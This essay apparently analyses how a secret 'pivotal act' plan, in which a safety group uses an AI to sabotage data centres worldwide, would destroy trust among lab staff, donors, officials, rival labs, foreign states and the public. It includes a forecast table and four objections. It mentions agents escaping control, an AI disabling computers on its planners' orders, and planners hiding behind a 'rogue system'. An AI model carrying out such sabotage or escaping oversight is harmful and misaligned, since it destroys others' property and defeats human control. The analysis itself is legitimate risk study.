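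Other critics found different motives in the same essay. The Washington Free Beacon's *Hey Dario* (2026) introduced Amodei as "the effective altruist". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed that a commercial race was dangerous but pointed out that Anthropic was winning it, and did not want Amodei to have so much power. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption "a ruse". Ngo would have predicted much of this, since these critics all asked who would gain control.

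The suit is a limited precedent because a complaint is only an accusation, and this one targets four large companies rather than the AI safety community. The subscribers do not object to a company slowing down on its own, or to companies asking Congress for regulation. Their lead lawyer said that AI "could kill us all" if self-serving private agreements governed its safety. The subscribers therefore object to how the companies behaved, while accepting that AI is dangerous.

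The suit still suggests what would happen if a secret plan leaked. Amodei's critics had to infer hidden motives from a public essay, but a leaked plan would reveal them directly. Critics could also reinterpret earlier appeals for cooperation as cover for the plan, even appeals by people who had known nothing about it. Amodei could answer his accusers by pointing to what he had published, and the law still let his company slow down alone or lobby for a treaty. So the suit doesn't show that openness is useless, though a supporter of pivotal acts might conclude that it is because it leads to accusations anyway.

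### Forecasts by audience

These forecasts apply to planners who belong to a recognised safety organisation or AI company. Most of the reactions would be milder if the planners were strangers who had only read the community's forums.

| Audience | Exposed before the attempt | Exposed during it | Exposed after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Laboratory staff** | Resignations and leaks within days; less access for safety teams | Most try to stop it | Many refuse to work with the planners' associates |
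| **Donors** | Grants pause within weeks; some money moves to unconnected groups | Payments stop | Large donors face investigation; many small donors leave for good |
| **Officials** | Criminal inquiries; fewer meetings with safety advisers | Emergency control of the company | Security agencies take charge of AI policy |
| **Rival laboratories** | Lawsuits, tighter security and faster development | They disconnect and defend their systems | They seek compensation and try to rebuild |
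| **Foreign states** | Suspicion of the planners' government | They may assume that government is attacking | Retaliation, or demands for control over the AI |
| **Public** | Many hear of the community for the first time | Fear and confusion about who is responsible | Anger at the planners and greater fear of AI |

Trust would have the best chance of recovering if the plan came out early, when nobody had lost anything yet and prosecutors could treat it as a crime by named individuals. But it would probably still do more damage than FTX did. After FTX, 31% of the effective altruists surveyed had substantially lost trust in their leaders. If a leading safety organisation had planned sabotage, the share could easily pass half within two months. AI companies would have an obvious reason to restrict their own safety researchers, who often need deep access to the most capable models. Innocent researchers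 would then find it harder to do the work that might make a pivotal act unnecessary.

Donors to causes such as global health would probably distance themselves from AI safety quickly. Donors who still feared AI would have a reason to stay, but would want proof that someone was checking how their money was spent. Public trust took several years to recover after the charity scandals of the 2010s, and engagement with effective altruism began to grow again only in 2025. A plausible guess, then, is that trust among members and donors would take three to five years to recover after an early exposure. Officials' trust might take longer, because an adviser's rivals could bring up the plan at every appointment.

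When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's contract terms in February 2026, Pete Hegseth gave it until 5:01 on a Friday afternoon to accept them. Platformer reported that the Pentagon might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law designed to compel factories to serve the national interest. A government willing to threaten that over a contract would hardly let a company keep control of an AI built for sabotage.

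If the plan came to light during the attempt, people might not know at first that humans were behind it. After OpenAI's experimental agents escaped in July 2026, Dean Ball, the company's head of strategic futures, warned in an essay that AI agents could one day support themselves beyond human control, Axios reported. An AI disabling data centres on the planners' orders would look much like one acting on its own. The planners would be tempted to let everyone blame a rogue system, and if investigators later found the orders, that deception would be a second betrayal. A foreign government might act before the investigation finished. Beijing would have little reason to believe that an American company had attacked Chinese data centres without Washington's knowledge.

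A failed attempt would damage trust the most. People would have been harmed, the dangerous projects would continue, and the saboteurs' warnings would be no easier to verify than before. The public could still become more convinced of the danger, because an AI that had just destroyed computers around the world would be vivid evidence that AI can do enormous harm. Voters might then demand strict laws but want nobody from the AI safety community to help write them.

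### Four objections

The cases differ too much to support precise numbers, but the forecast that trust would fall is safer. The secrecy and crime in the FTX case reduced trust in the leaders of effective altruism, even though they had not committed the crime. OpenAI's directors committed no crime, but their secrecy left them with few allies when they needed them. Adding an attack on strangers' property seems unlikely to make people more forgiving. The comparison is least useful for predicting how foreign states would react, since they had no stake in FTX or OpenAI's board.

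Reputation could still matter after a pivotal act had succeeded. Some supporters of such acts disagree, because they think a ruined movement would matter little if everyone would otherwise have died. But destroying every AI chip would not destroy the knowledge of how to make more. The planners would have to stop other people from rebuilding for years or decades, which would take either cooperation or permanent coercion. Soares's promise to hand the future back also depends on other people believing it. Yudkowsky has written that he could not see how any group would realistically get into a position to carry out such an act, since he expected no AI company's owners or government to go along with one knowingly. A group that accepts the supporters' argument loses trust even if it never gets the chance to succeed.

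The public would thank the group for saving their lives, as others expect, only if they knew they had been in danger. If the group prevented extinction, there would be no deaths to show how serious the threat had been, while everyone would see the closed hospitals and lost savings that followed the destruction of the world's data centres. Gratitude is more likely if a rogue AI was already doing obvious damage when the group stopped it. But governments could then see the danger too, so the group would have a much weaker excuse for not asking them. Critch wanted the world to develop ways of destroying hardware in such an emergency, so long as AI companies were not the ones planning to build them.

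The objection that states would respond to an attack rather than a scandal is largely correct. Once computers began to fail, soldiers and intelligence agencies would matter more than donors or opinion polls, and some of the reactions in the table would have little to do with trust. But governments would still have to decide whom to believe. American officials would need to convince China that they had not ordered the attack. Any later treaty to limit AI would need experts whom both sides accepted to design the monitoring and inspect data centres. Many of the people best qualified for that work belong to the saboteurs' community.
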